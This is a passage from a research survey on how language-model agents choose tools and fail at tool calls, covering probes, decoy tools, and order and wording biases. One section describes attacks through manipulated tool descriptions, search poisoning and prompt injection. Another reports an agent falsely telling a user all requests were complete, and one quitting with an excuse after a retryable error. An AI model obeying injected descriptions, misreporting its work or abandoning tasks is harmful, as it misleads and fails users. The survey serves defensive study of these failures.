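For this part of the study, Chen computed the average log-probability of each candidate tool's name and counted the highest as the model's choice, rather than letting the models write their calls freely. Across 900 runs (300 tasks with three models), the models chose the right tool 702 times and the wrong one 198 times. When they chose wrong, the right tool's definition received more attention than any other in 80% of cases, compared with 21% expected by chance, and more than the chosen tool's definition in 90%.

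If the model already attends to the right tool, making that tool more prominent in the prompt shouldn't help much. Chen tried several repairs on the same runs, with these results in percent:

| Repair | Failures recovered | Successes broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0 |
| Move the right tool to the front | 18.2 | 5.1 | 78.0 |
| List the right tool twice | 16.7 | 4.1 | 78.4 |
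| Raise the score of the right tool's name | 59.1 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| Boost attention to the right tool's definition | 90.9 | 2.7 | 95.9 |
| Steer the hidden state towards the right tool | 90.9 | 1.9 | 96.6 |

Moving the right tool to the front of the list fixed 36 failures but caused about as many new ones, so accuracy didn't change. The attention boost, which adds 8 to the attention scores for the right tool's definition throughout the network, fixed 180 of the 198 failures. Chen concludes that the fault is in the "readout", the late step in which the model uses the information it has processed to choose a tool.

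### Is the last step at fault?

The repairs that work best and the two prompt edits all depend on knowing the right tool, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference in results. But the repairs push the model toward that tool much harder. Moving a definition to the front doesn't tell the model to call that tool, while adding 8 to an attention score multiplies the weight by about 3,000 before the model rescales all the weights to add up to one. In a separate test, boosting attention to a wrong tool's definition cut the probability of the right tool to 0.02. This shows that attention can control the choice, but not what went wrong in the original failures. A prompt that names the right tool would be a fairer comparison for the repairs, but Chen's comparison doesn't include one.

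Chen also points out that the attention boost and the steering fixed largely the same failures. The overlap, which is the number of failures both fixed divided by the number at least one fixed, is 0.87. Two unrelated repairs that each fixed 90.9% of the failures would have an expected overlap of 0.83, so this is very little evidence that the two repairs are related. Chen concedes that part of the overlap is mechanical, because both repairs point at the right tool.

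Chen's better reply is a selector that isn't given the right answer. It takes the three tool names with the highest scores and, if the top two are close, picks the tool whose definition receives the most attention. On the BFCL tasks, this raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%: it corrected 128 choices and turned 21 correct ones into errors. On Seal-Tools, a second benchmark, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 90.7%. The selector also helped two newer models, Qwen3-8B and the tool-trained xLAM-2-8B. The attention pattern evidently contains usable information about which tool is right.

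The selector's baseline, however, is the accuracy under Chen's scoring method. When the same three models wrote freely, they named the right tool in 92.9% of runs, more than the selector's 89.9%. Free writing produced only about 64 wrong names in 900 runs, so at least two thirds of the 198 failures occurred only because of how Chen scored the candidates. They may be a poor guide to the mistakes of a deployed agent, which writes its calls freely.

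Chen repeated the attention boost with free writing. The boost of 8 was now far too strong and cut the share of right names from 92.9% to 20%. A boost of 2 corrected 67% of the wrong names and made 4% of the right ones wrong, so this repair does work on some real errors. When calls were judged on both name and arguments, the same boost fixed 13% of the faulty calls and broke 13% of the correct ones. This lowered accuracy because more calls had been correct to begin with.

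The selector has the same limit. When Chen forced the model to use the function name the selector chose, the share of fully correct calls was 18.3 points lower than when the model wrote the call freely. Chen attributes the loss to the forced opening, which takes the model out of its usual call format. Putting the selector's choice in the prompt as a hint raised accuracy by 1.8 points, within the margin of error. Chen therefore limits the claim to choosing a function, not filling in its arguments. In a scripted multi-turn test based on τ-bench, where agents serve airline customers, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points because attention at the last input token was a poor guide to the right tool.

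Chen cites the tool vectors as independent evidence for a fault in the readout, but they don't directly show one. Without steering, Wu and colleagues' eight models named the right tool for 80 to 100% of the test requests. Steering them to another tool shows how to change a choice that is usually correct, but it doesn't explain why a model makes a wrong one.

Tool vectors may identify the right tool simply by matching the topic of the request. A hidden state might resemble the weather vector only because the request is about weather. Wu and colleagues tested this on BFCL with a small text encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. Given only the request, with no tool list or hidden states, the encoder found the right tool 81% of the time. The hidden states of the seven language models they compared did so 53 to 82% of the time. Some of those models had not yet been trained to follow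 instructions. One of these, the base version of Gemma 3 4B, wrote the right tool's name in only 3% of cases, although its hidden state pointed to the right tool in 75%. A model can therefore contain information about the needed tool before it has learned to act on it, but that information may come only from the request.

Wu and colleagues give two main replies. The first comes from the airline tasks in τ-bench, where all the tools share one broad topic. Across five models, a linear probe on the hidden state predicted the next tool in 61 to 89% of cases, while always guessing the most frequent tool would have been right in at most 27 to 57%. Steering between airline-specific tools also worked, in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen 3 4B.

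For the second, they deleted the requested tool from the list and left the request unchanged. In 35 cases across three models, the model then named another tool from the list. They could identify this replacement from the last-layer hidden state after the deletion in 22 of those cases, and from the state before the deletion in 7. A text encoder given only the request would have produced the same vector both times. The hidden state therefore reflects the available tools as well as the topic, and carries some information about which tool the model will choose. This doesn't establish that a model that chooses the wrong tool had identified the right one.

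If the hidden state were generally a better guide to the right tool than the model's output, replacing the model's choice with the tool whose vector is nearest to the hidden state should improve task success. Wu and colleagues tried this with five models on 20 multi-turn airline tasks. Task success changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points, and with so few tasks, none of the changes was statistically significant. They have not tested adding steering vectors during multi-turn tasks.

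The experiments make it plausible that small models sometimes identify the right tool internally but name a different one. They don't show how often this happens when a model writes its calls freely. Both studies tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the leading closed models make the same mistake.

### Warnings before a call runs

A warning can be useful even when the cause of an error is unclear, because the harness could hold a doubtful call until a person approves it. Wu and colleagues compare a request with each tool's vector and treat a small gap between the two highest similarities as a warning. On BFCL, the AUROC of this gap (the chance that a random wrong call has a smaller gap than a random right one) ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across four models.

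For Gemma 3 4B, withholding the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have caught 15 of its 20 wrong choices, but it would also have held up about 130 correct calls. For Qwen 3 4B, the same policy would have caught only 43% of the errors. These estimates are rough because each model made only 13 to 61 errors. Wu and colleagues don't propose a threshold for blocking calls.

The model's output probabilities can also be used to predict errors. Comparing the probabilities of the full names of the two most likely tools worked about as well as the gap. But this takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt, while computing the gap adds less than a tenth of a millisecond. Comparing only the names' first tokens is as fast as computing the gap, but it predicted errors less well on three of the four models.

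Chen's attention measure, taken before the call, also separates right choices from wrong ones on BFCL, with an AUROC of 0.79. A harness can't use it as a warning in that form, because it compares attention on the right tool with attention on the others, and the right tool isn't known in advance.

Multi-step tasks are a harder test. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work. They trained probes on the hidden state just before each call in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Under ordinary conditions, the probes' AUROC was 0.62 to 0.70. The average entropy of the call's tokens, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.72 to 0.80, but the differences were not statistically significant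 after correction for multiple comparisons. Entropy also gives a later warning than the probes, because it is available only after the model has written the call, including its arguments.

A warning at that stage can still prevent harm because the harness has not yet run the call. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested several warning signals on eight small open models. One of the simplest, the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the call, reached an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 on tasks that the available tools could solve. Methods that sampled ten more responses and measured how much they varied were not clearly better.

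*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to detect wrong tool calls. Checks that ran the model several times and compared its calls were right about 94% of the time, while a classifier that uses the model's hidden states was right 73 to 86% of the time. But for Qwen-7B, the repeated-run checks missed more than half of the wrong calls, and their accuracy could still be high because most calls were correct. They also can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

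The strongest results come from Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They ran 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on single-turn BFCL tasks. For the models that got more than 80% of the calls right, they trained probes to detect errors from the hidden state at the last token of the written call. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those for 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those for models of about 8 billion. Probes trained on some kinds of error, such as missing arguments, also detected others, such as invented tool names.

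| Warning signal | Source | Available | Errors counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between tool vectors | Wu and colleagues | Before the call | Wrong tool | 0.61–0.78 |
| Probe on the last input token | Bhandari and Lingthep | Before the call | Wrong tool, arguments or sequence | 0.62–0.70 |
| Entropy of the call's tokens | Bhandari and Lingthep | After writing | Wrong tool, arguments or sequence | 0.72–0.80 |
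| Summed log-probability of the call | Ye and colleagues | After writing | Wrong tool or arguments | 0.71–0.77 |
| Probe on the call's last token | Yeats and colleagues | After writing | Wrong tool, arguments or format | Mostly above 0.80 |

The rows come from different models, tasks and definitions of error, so small differences between them mean little. The later signals are based on more information, and they cover wrong arguments, which are more common than wrong tools.

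Even a probe with a high AUROC produces many false alarms when most calls are correct. When set to catch 90% of faulty calls, Yeats and colleagues' probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls by 70-billion-parameter models and 50 to 60% of those by the smaller models. Suppose a large model writes 1,000 calls, 100 of them faulty. The probe would flag 90 faulty calls and about 306 correct ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. That may be acceptable for bank transfers, where a person would want to check many calls anyway, but for calendar searches it would mean stopping more than a third of all calls to prevent errors that usually do no harm.

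## How do the number, names and descriptions of tools change the choice?

Developers control the list of tools that a model receives. They set its length and order, and they write the tool definitions or choose whose to include. Each of these choices can change which tool the model calls, even when the request and the tools' underlying code stay the same.

### The length of the list

Tool lists grow quickly because a single MCP server can add dozens of tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from late 2025, describes a setup with five servers, including GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts.

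Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, use this example to argue that showing a model every tool leaves almost no selectivity over chance. Their argument concerns the step before the model's choice, when software picks K of the N available tools to show. They count this step as a success if at least one of the K tools suits the task. If R of the N tools suit it, a random selection succeeds with probability

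P(chance) = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K tools from N. They measure selectivity in bits:

selectivity = log₂(P(observed) / P(chance))

One bit means that the software succeeds twice as often as a random selection would. For the 58-tool example, they assume that four tools suit the task. Software that never fails can then reach at most these values:

| Tools shown | Random selection succeeds | Highest possible selectivity |
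|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

As a rule of thumb, they calculate λ = K × R / N, the average number of suitable tools in a random selection of K tools from N, where R of the N are suitable. When λ reaches 3 to 5, a random selection includes at least one suitable tool 95 to 99% of the time, which they describe as a collapse of selectivity. With all 58 tools shown, λ is 4.

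But the last row of the table is true by definition, because software that shows every tool hasn't selected anything and is certain to include a suitable one. The model still has to pick a tool, and a random pick would be suitable only 4 times in 58, or 7% of the time. A model that always picks a suitable tool beats that by 3.9 bits. So the calculation is a good reason not to credit software for including a suitable tool in a long list, but it doesn't predict that the model will choose badly from that list. Repantis and colleagues leave a test with real agents to future work.

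Their experiments used documents rather than tools. In one, a search program fetched forum posts for a language model that had to answer a multiple-choice question, and any post from the right category counted as relevant. When the search returned 100 posts instead of 10, the results always included a relevant post, as 100 random posts almost always would, but the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search program and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so the drops amount to eight and five questions. They suggest that extra text can distract a model, and extra tool definitions may do the same.

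In *ToolWeaver*, Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to call tools from ToolBench's catalog of nearly 47,000, then sorted its failures by the first error in each run. The first error was a wrong tool in 71% of failures on the simplest tasks, which need one tool, and in 95% on the hardest, which combine tools from different categories. The model completed about the same share of tasks in both settings (53% and 52%). The catalog was the same size in both, so the increase comes from the tasks rather than the number of tools. In Chen's tests on BFCL, by contrast, most faulty calls named the right tool.

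Adding irrelevant tools while keeping the tasks the same tests the effect of list length more directly. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 47 tasks in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, stock trading and similar work. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, completed markedly fewer tasks when the list grew to more than 300 tools. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, performed almost as well as before. With every tool listed, Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of any model but completed only 55% of the tasks, while human volunteers with the same tools completed 94%. For the newer models, the length of the list explains little of that gap. Much of the rest comes from how agents check the state of an application and respond to errors.

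### Decoy tools

Tools that resemble the right one are a harder test than irrelevant ones. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) made six altered copies of each of 12 working tools for weather, math, files, search and databases. Each copy, called a canary tool, has one specific flaw, so a call to it shows what kind of mistake the model made.

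Eight models each attempted 120 tasks with no decoys, with the kinds of decoy assigned to each task, and with all six kinds. Each combination ran three times, with the tools in a different order each time, for a total of 8,640 runs. For each kind of decoy, the table shows the percentage of tasks assigned that kind in which models called it at least once. The "hosted" models are two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

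| Decoy | Flaw | Hosted models, average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Boasts of power that the task doesn't need | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description omits | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| Granularity trap | Works only for one case, such as one city | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old, stored data | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
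| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key that the agent doesn't have | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

The small models called nearly every kind of decoy. The hosted models rarely called the last four kinds, whose flaws are visible in their definitions. The two kinds they called more often hide the flaw. A capability mirage's description contains only praise, and a prerequisite trap's description leaves out the login, although it does mark the tool as one for private resources. The hosted models apparently use the definitions well but rely on them even when they leave out a flaw.

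Calling a capability mirage may not be a mistake. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as having "research-grade accuracy", instead of `convert_units`. Anand and Chattaraj count this as poor reasoning because the task didn't need the extra power. But the tool's definition gave no indication that it would do the job worse or cost more.

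The share of calls that went to decoys, averaged across tasks, varied widely between models. It was 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 29.1% for Qwen3-8B, 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The decoys lowered GPT-5.2's task success by 11 percentage points but did not significantly change that of the two Claude models.

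Anand and Chattaraj repeated the test with plainer wording, such as "extended precision", to check whether strong models had avoided the decoys only because phrases such as "research-grade" made them easy to spot. The average for the three most capable models barely changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1 called the capability mirage in 49% of cases, down from 58%, so the boastful wording had made it more likely to call that tool.

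Adding more decoys didn't always cause more errors. With all six kinds present, five of the six hosted models sent a smaller share of their calls to decoys, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent a larger share. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 29% to 72% as it called decoys repeatedly.

### The order of the list

Sometimes several tools can do the job equally well, especially when they come from different providers. In August and September 2026, Li, Qiao and Gao (*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, 2026) gave five models a request and two, three or five tools that differed in only one respect, such as their names. When two tools for placing an order differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models picked the first one in 92 to 100% of trials.

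*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found a similar preference in GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. When two tools had identical listings, the first received 86% of the calls and the second 14%. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had already reported that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the first of two identical tools more often.

A model can favor different positions in different tests. In an exploratory part of Wang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings 21% of the time. The same model picked the first tool in every trial when Li, Qiao and Gao varied the names of their order-placing tools. So a developer can't look up which position a model favors and put the best tool there.

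Order matters much less when only one tool can satisfy the request. Li, Qiao and Gao gave one of two email tools an extra parameter (a named input), `cc`, for copying in another person. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second. But order has affected task success in older models. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) reports that shuffling the tools lowered an open DeepSeek model's success from 41% to 27% on one set of tasks, while GPT-3.5's changed by only about 3 points.

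### Names and parameters

Developers describe the same function in very different ways. In a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, Li, Qiao and Gao found 169 records named `send_email` with 78 different sets of parameters. To separate the effect of such differences from that of order, they fitted this formula to the models' choices:

P(tool i) = exp(β × xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × xⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the first of two wordings and 0 if it has the second, β is the effect of the wording, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's position. The sum is over all tools in the list. Suppose two tools differ in wording and β is 3.82, the median size of the clear effects for parameters. If position made no difference, the odds that the model would choose the tool with the first wording over the other would be e^3.82, or about 46 to 1. If the other tool had a position advantage of 2, the odds would fall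 to e^1.82, or about 6 to 1.

Changes to parameters had the largest and most consistent effects. When an email tool's recipient parameter was renamed from `to` to `recipient_id`, all five models picked the renamed tool over the original in only 1 to 10% of trials. A tool that used `receiver` did nearly as well as the original, at 35 to 51%. `recipient_id` probably did worse because it suggests an internal ID, while the user has given an email address. The disadvantage disappeared when Li, Qiao and Gao added the same explanation of the field to both tools.

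The models also tended to choose tools with separate parameters over tools that grouped several values in a single container. For creating an issue in a code repository, they chose the tool with separate parameters at least 93% of the time. They also tended to choose tools whose descriptions explained the parameters, with a clear effect in 21 of 30 estimates, always in favor of the fuller description. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates. However, this test compared different names for the same function, so names may still matter when two tools do different things.

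Most of these choices were harmless because either tool would have worked, but the request to copy someone in required the only tool with a `cc` parameter. When that tool also used `recipient_id`, three of the five models picked it in only 53 to 67% of trials. In most of the other trials, they chose an email tool that couldn't copy anyone in. The tests covered single requests, no tool actually ran, and the models' reasoning was switched off or set to a minimum, so an agent that reasons first might do better.

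### Praise in descriptions

Wang tested whether sales language affects which tool a model chooses. Each trial offered two tools with the same core description, but one description also included up to four kinds of praise: superlatives, popularity, endorsements and promises of good results. Using all four raised the tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 43 for GPT-5.4 mini, averaged over both orders of the two tools. Adding a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, worked about as well as adding one superlative ("a world-class weather forecast tool").

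Praise also led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job, but only when the tool's numeric limit was too low for the task. In those cases, praise raised nano's rate of wrong choices from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file and the tool had a 5 MB limit. Nano chose that tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the results, and the numeric cases cover few applications, so the pattern needs confirmation.

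### Better definitions

Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. It gives no figure for the effect of renaming them. It also advises writing more specific names and descriptions, for example replacing `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders` and a sentence on what one can search by and what the tool returns.

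In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. Sample calls can show details that a format specification leaves out. For example, a specification can require that a date be text without showing whether to write "Nov 6, 2024" or "2024-11-06". Anthropic suggests one to five examples per tool, and only where the correct usage isn't obvious.

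Wang moved limits and capabilities out of the prose and into labelled fields. When one tool's limit was too low for the task, nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials with prose listings that praised the weaker tool, and in 88% with labelled fields and no sales text. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, because nano chose correctly in 84% of trials when the prose contained none. Some errors probably came from mismatched units, such as a five-minute job and a limit in seconds, so it may help to state limits in the units that users use in their requests.

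A developer can vary the order of the tools to spread the effects of a position preference among them, but no wording removes the preference. *BiasBusters* (2025), a benchmark of interchangeable tools, runs each request five times and rotates the list of five tools so that each appears once in every position. If the order were fixed, a preference for the first position could look like a preference for a particular tool.

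### Searching for tools on demand

A developer with hundreds of tools can also shorten the list the model sees without removing any. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few common tools. When it needs another tool, it searches by name or description, which adds the matching definitions to its input. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the initial input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

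On Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model gained fewer points, but it had fewer errors to correct. Tool search cut the older model's errors by 49% and the newer one's by 42%.

OpenAI added tool search to its interface with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that tool search reduced total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark, with 36 MCP servers connected.

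Search can also make an agent much worse, because a model can't call a tool that the search misses. Li, Yang and colleagues compared several ways of supplying the tools in ComplexMCP, with these rates of task success in percent:

| Tools supplied | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All definitions from the start | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| The model searches whenever it needs a tool | 36.9 | 25.5 |
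| One search at the start, 60 tools | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| One search at the start, 30 tools | 13.5 | 11.3 |

They think the cause is that many tasks need tools the request doesn't hint at. To send a message in their simulated chat application, for example, an agent may first have to look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. A search for tools that resemble "send a message" is unlikely to find the one for unblocking contacts. Letting the model search again as it works helps, but the model still has to suspect that such a tool exists.

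Claude Opus 4 gained 25 points from tool search in Anthropic's tests but lost 16 in ComplexMCP. The two used different tasks and search methods. ComplexMCP searched with a small text encoder, which a better search engine might outperform, and ComplexMCP's tasks depend unusually heavily on preparatory steps. Providing the full list of tools also adds cost, because the harness resends it each time it runs the model. Gemini 3 Flash ran 12 times in an average task, with about 30,000 tokens of definitions each time, so it processed about 360,000 tokens of definitions per task. Most of these were charged at the lower price for repeated input.

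Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded and using the system prompt to describe what other kinds of tools are available, so that the model has some idea what to search for. It considers search less useful when there are fewer than ten tools, when their definitions are short, or when the agent uses all of them in every session. The calendar assistant, which has only three tools, would not benefit from search.

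### Manipulated descriptions

When anyone can publish a tool, providers have a reason to write descriptions that attract calls. Wang's results with ordinary praise show that this takes little skill. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* found that edits to a description can increase a tool's use more than tenfold. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can revise a tool's name and description step by step until agents favor it.

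*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious tools with attractive descriptions. These are more dangerous than tools from a provider that only wants more traffic, which may still work. A malicious tool's operator receives whatever arguments the model writes. If an agent picks a malicious email tool, the operator gets the message and the addresses, and can return any result.

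Other attacks target the search that comes before the choice. Shi, Yuan and colleagues developed ToolHijacker, which plants a tool document in a library so that agents consistently choose the attacker's tool. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) showed that a few planted tools can crowd the valid ones out of the search results. The model then never receives the right tool's definition, so it cannot choose that tool.

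An attacker can also put instructions to the model in a tool's description, which is known as prompt injection. The instructions may affect what the model does even if it never calls that tool, because the description is already part of its input.

Warning the model is the simplest defence, but it works poorly. Wang added a notice to the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners. Of five models, it affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose share of calls to the promoted tool fell by 12 points. Mo and colleagues also found that their attack still worked against defences written into the prompt. A "Sponsored" label on the tool's listing had a larger effect, lowering the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of Wang's models, though it barely changed in the fifth, DeepSeek-V3. These figures come from the exploratory part of Wang's work, and a label helps only if someone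 other than the provider attaches it.

Wang therefore wants tool registries to publish tools' limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and randomize the order of listings before the model sees them. This would make praise in tool descriptions less effective, but a provider could still enter a false limit. The model can't detect that from the definition, so someone has to test the tool, or the developer has to admit only tools from trusted providers and review the definitions again whenever they change.

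## What happens after a bad or failed call?

A call can name the right tool and still be wrong. If the harness or the tool rejects it, the model receives an error and can try again. If the call runs, the mistake enters the calendar, database or bank account that later steps rely on.

### Seven kinds of error

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brings together 27 papers on how agents fail. For tool calls, it draws on the seven error types of *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 150 requests. The last column shows whether a harness can prevent the error by enforcing the format in the tool definition.

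| Error | Example | Does enforcing the format prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | Moving a meeting without emailing the participants | No |
| Wrong argument value | Requesting workplace jokes when the user wants food jokes | Rarely |
| Wrong argument name | Writing `releasestart` instead of `startyear` | Yes |
| Wrong argument type | Writing the text "True" instead of a true-or-false value | Yes |
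| Repeated call | Making exactly the same call again | No |
| Invented tool name | Calling a tool that isn't in the list | Yes |
| Invalid format | Leaving out a bracket | Yes |

A format check rarely catches the errors ToolScan counts as wrong values, though it does catch a missing required argument. The most common error among the models ToolScan tested, most of them from 2023 and 2024, was making too few calls. When a request contained several questions, GPT models often answered the first and stopped.

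### Valid calls can still be wrong

A harness can compare each finished call with the tool definition and return an error if they don't match. Constrained decoding prevents such mismatches. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains that at each step, software checks every possible next token against the required format, sets the probability of the invalid ones to zero, and samples from the rest. In a call to `move_event`, for example, the value of `new_start` has to begin with a quotation mark because the definition requires text.

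Constrained decoding helps small models most. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced valid output 79 to 93% of the time without constraints and 100% of the time with them. The added time depends on the library. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a format and usually slowed generation by less than 4%, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and slowed most models by 9 to 13%.

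A valid format doesn't make a call correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constraints changed BFCL accuracy by 0.0 points for Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls every time. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), constraints removed misspelled argument names, but the model still chose wrong values that the constraints permitted and left out optional arguments that the request implied.

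Constraints can also cause errors. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of permitted tool names may leave out the answer "no tool". Suppose a model gives "no tool" a probability of 0.7, a weather tool 0.2 and all other tools 0.1. If the constraint removes "no tool", the weather tool's probability rises to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. Adding "no tool" to the list may not prevent such errors. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* included it, but constraints still lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 83.6% to 60.9% on a benchmark that tests whether models avoid calling unsuitable tools. On another benchmark, constraints raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct tool choices from 49.5% to 78.1%.

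According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), constraints do harm when they turn visible format failures into decisions that are correctly formatted but wrong. A harness can reject a malformed call, but it will run a wrong call if the format is valid.

Stronger models seldom make format errors. In ComplexMCP, the benchmark of simulated applications by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 wrote no malformed calls. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.68 calls per task that were well formed but failed when run, for example because a user ID didn't exist. The human volunteers averaged 0.51 but completed far more tasks. The number of failed calls therefore explains little of the gap, which must come mostly from what happens after those calls and from mistakes that produce no error.

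### Mistakes that produce no error

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls an action a silent failure if it appears to succeed but does something other than what was intended. In a simple example from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an agent to reply to the latest request for a packet, but the inbox contains an older request and a newer look-alike from a different sender. The email tool will send a reply to either one, so only the model can detect the problem.

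Li and colleagues found a "clean-slate" bias, in which agents often act as if an application were empty when they start. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana from an earlier session. The agent added the requested items and checked out without looking in the cart, so the user also paid for the banana.

In another task, a user named Bobby Shaw wanted to fly to Warsaw. Gemini 3 Flash found one saved passenger, Carl Lee, and booked the seat for him. It then checked out everything on the list without looking at the existing bookings, which included an unpaid one for Lee, and told the user that all the requests were complete. It could have looked up the bookings and the user's name with two harmless calls.

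### Faults at different stages

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, introduced faults separately at four stages of a tool call. They tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 16 simulated tools. Without faults, the models succeeded in 97.9% of cases on average. Altered tool names and descriptions lowered this to 91.8%, unclear or contradictory requests to 77.3%, and timeouts and other problems in running the tool to 68.8%. Damage to the content of the result had the largest effect, with only 45.5% success. (These models had to interpret a faulty result, which is a different problem from ignoring a good one.)

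The hardest faults removed evidence from the tool's result. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 27.8% of these cases. A human check of 60 of them found that at least a partial answer was recoverable in 68.3%. These figures overstate the gap, because the human check counted partial answers while the models had to return the complete original answer. For the most heavily damaged results, the human check found at least a partial answer in 7 of 20 cases, and only 1 of 48 was solved by any model. An agent missing that much evidence should usually call the tool again or say that data is missing, but the scoring gave no credit for either.

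An error in a log may result from an earlier one. If an altered name leads a model to the wrong tool, the model will also write the wrong arguments, and a developer who sees only the arguments may try to fix the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues' scoring program therefore traces each failure back to the earliest stage that could explain it. Correcting that stage would have rescued the task in 71 of the 98 failed cases they checked (72.4%).

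That figure combines easy and hard cases. In 48 of the 98, the model had made only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. In 28, one error appeared to have caused others, and correcting it rescued 23 of those cases. In the remaining 22, the model had made several independent errors, and a single correction rescued none. A single correction also rescued none of the cases in which the fault arose while the tool was running.

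Two small experiments with GPT-5.4 mini are better evidence that finding the right stage matters, because Zheng and colleagues reran the model. When they added plain aliases to obscure tool names, it went from completing 21 of 30 tasks to completing all 30. In the second experiment, which used unclear requests, their program had traced most argument errors to the choice of tool. Consistent with that, the model completed 21 of 30 tasks both before and after it was told to reason carefully about the arguments.

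### Giving up after a passing error

The models in ToolRobustBench correctly judged whether a failed call was worth retrying 94.9% of the time, but an agent may still not retry. In one ComplexMCP task, GPT-5.1 had to like a contact's latest post. The tool returned a network error with the words "please try again", and GPT-5.1 also had a tool for improving the connection. Without retrying or using that tool, it told the user that a network issue had kept it from finishing, then ended its turn.

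Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism", although the record shows only that the model stopped and gave an excuse, not that it had a strategy. They consider it the main reason GPT-5.1 completed just 19% of the tasks. Consistent with this, the model averaged 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's current models.

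A harness could retry failed calls itself. This is safe for liking a post, since the same person can't like a post twice, but retrying a payment can be expensive because the payment may go through twice.

### A payment that times out

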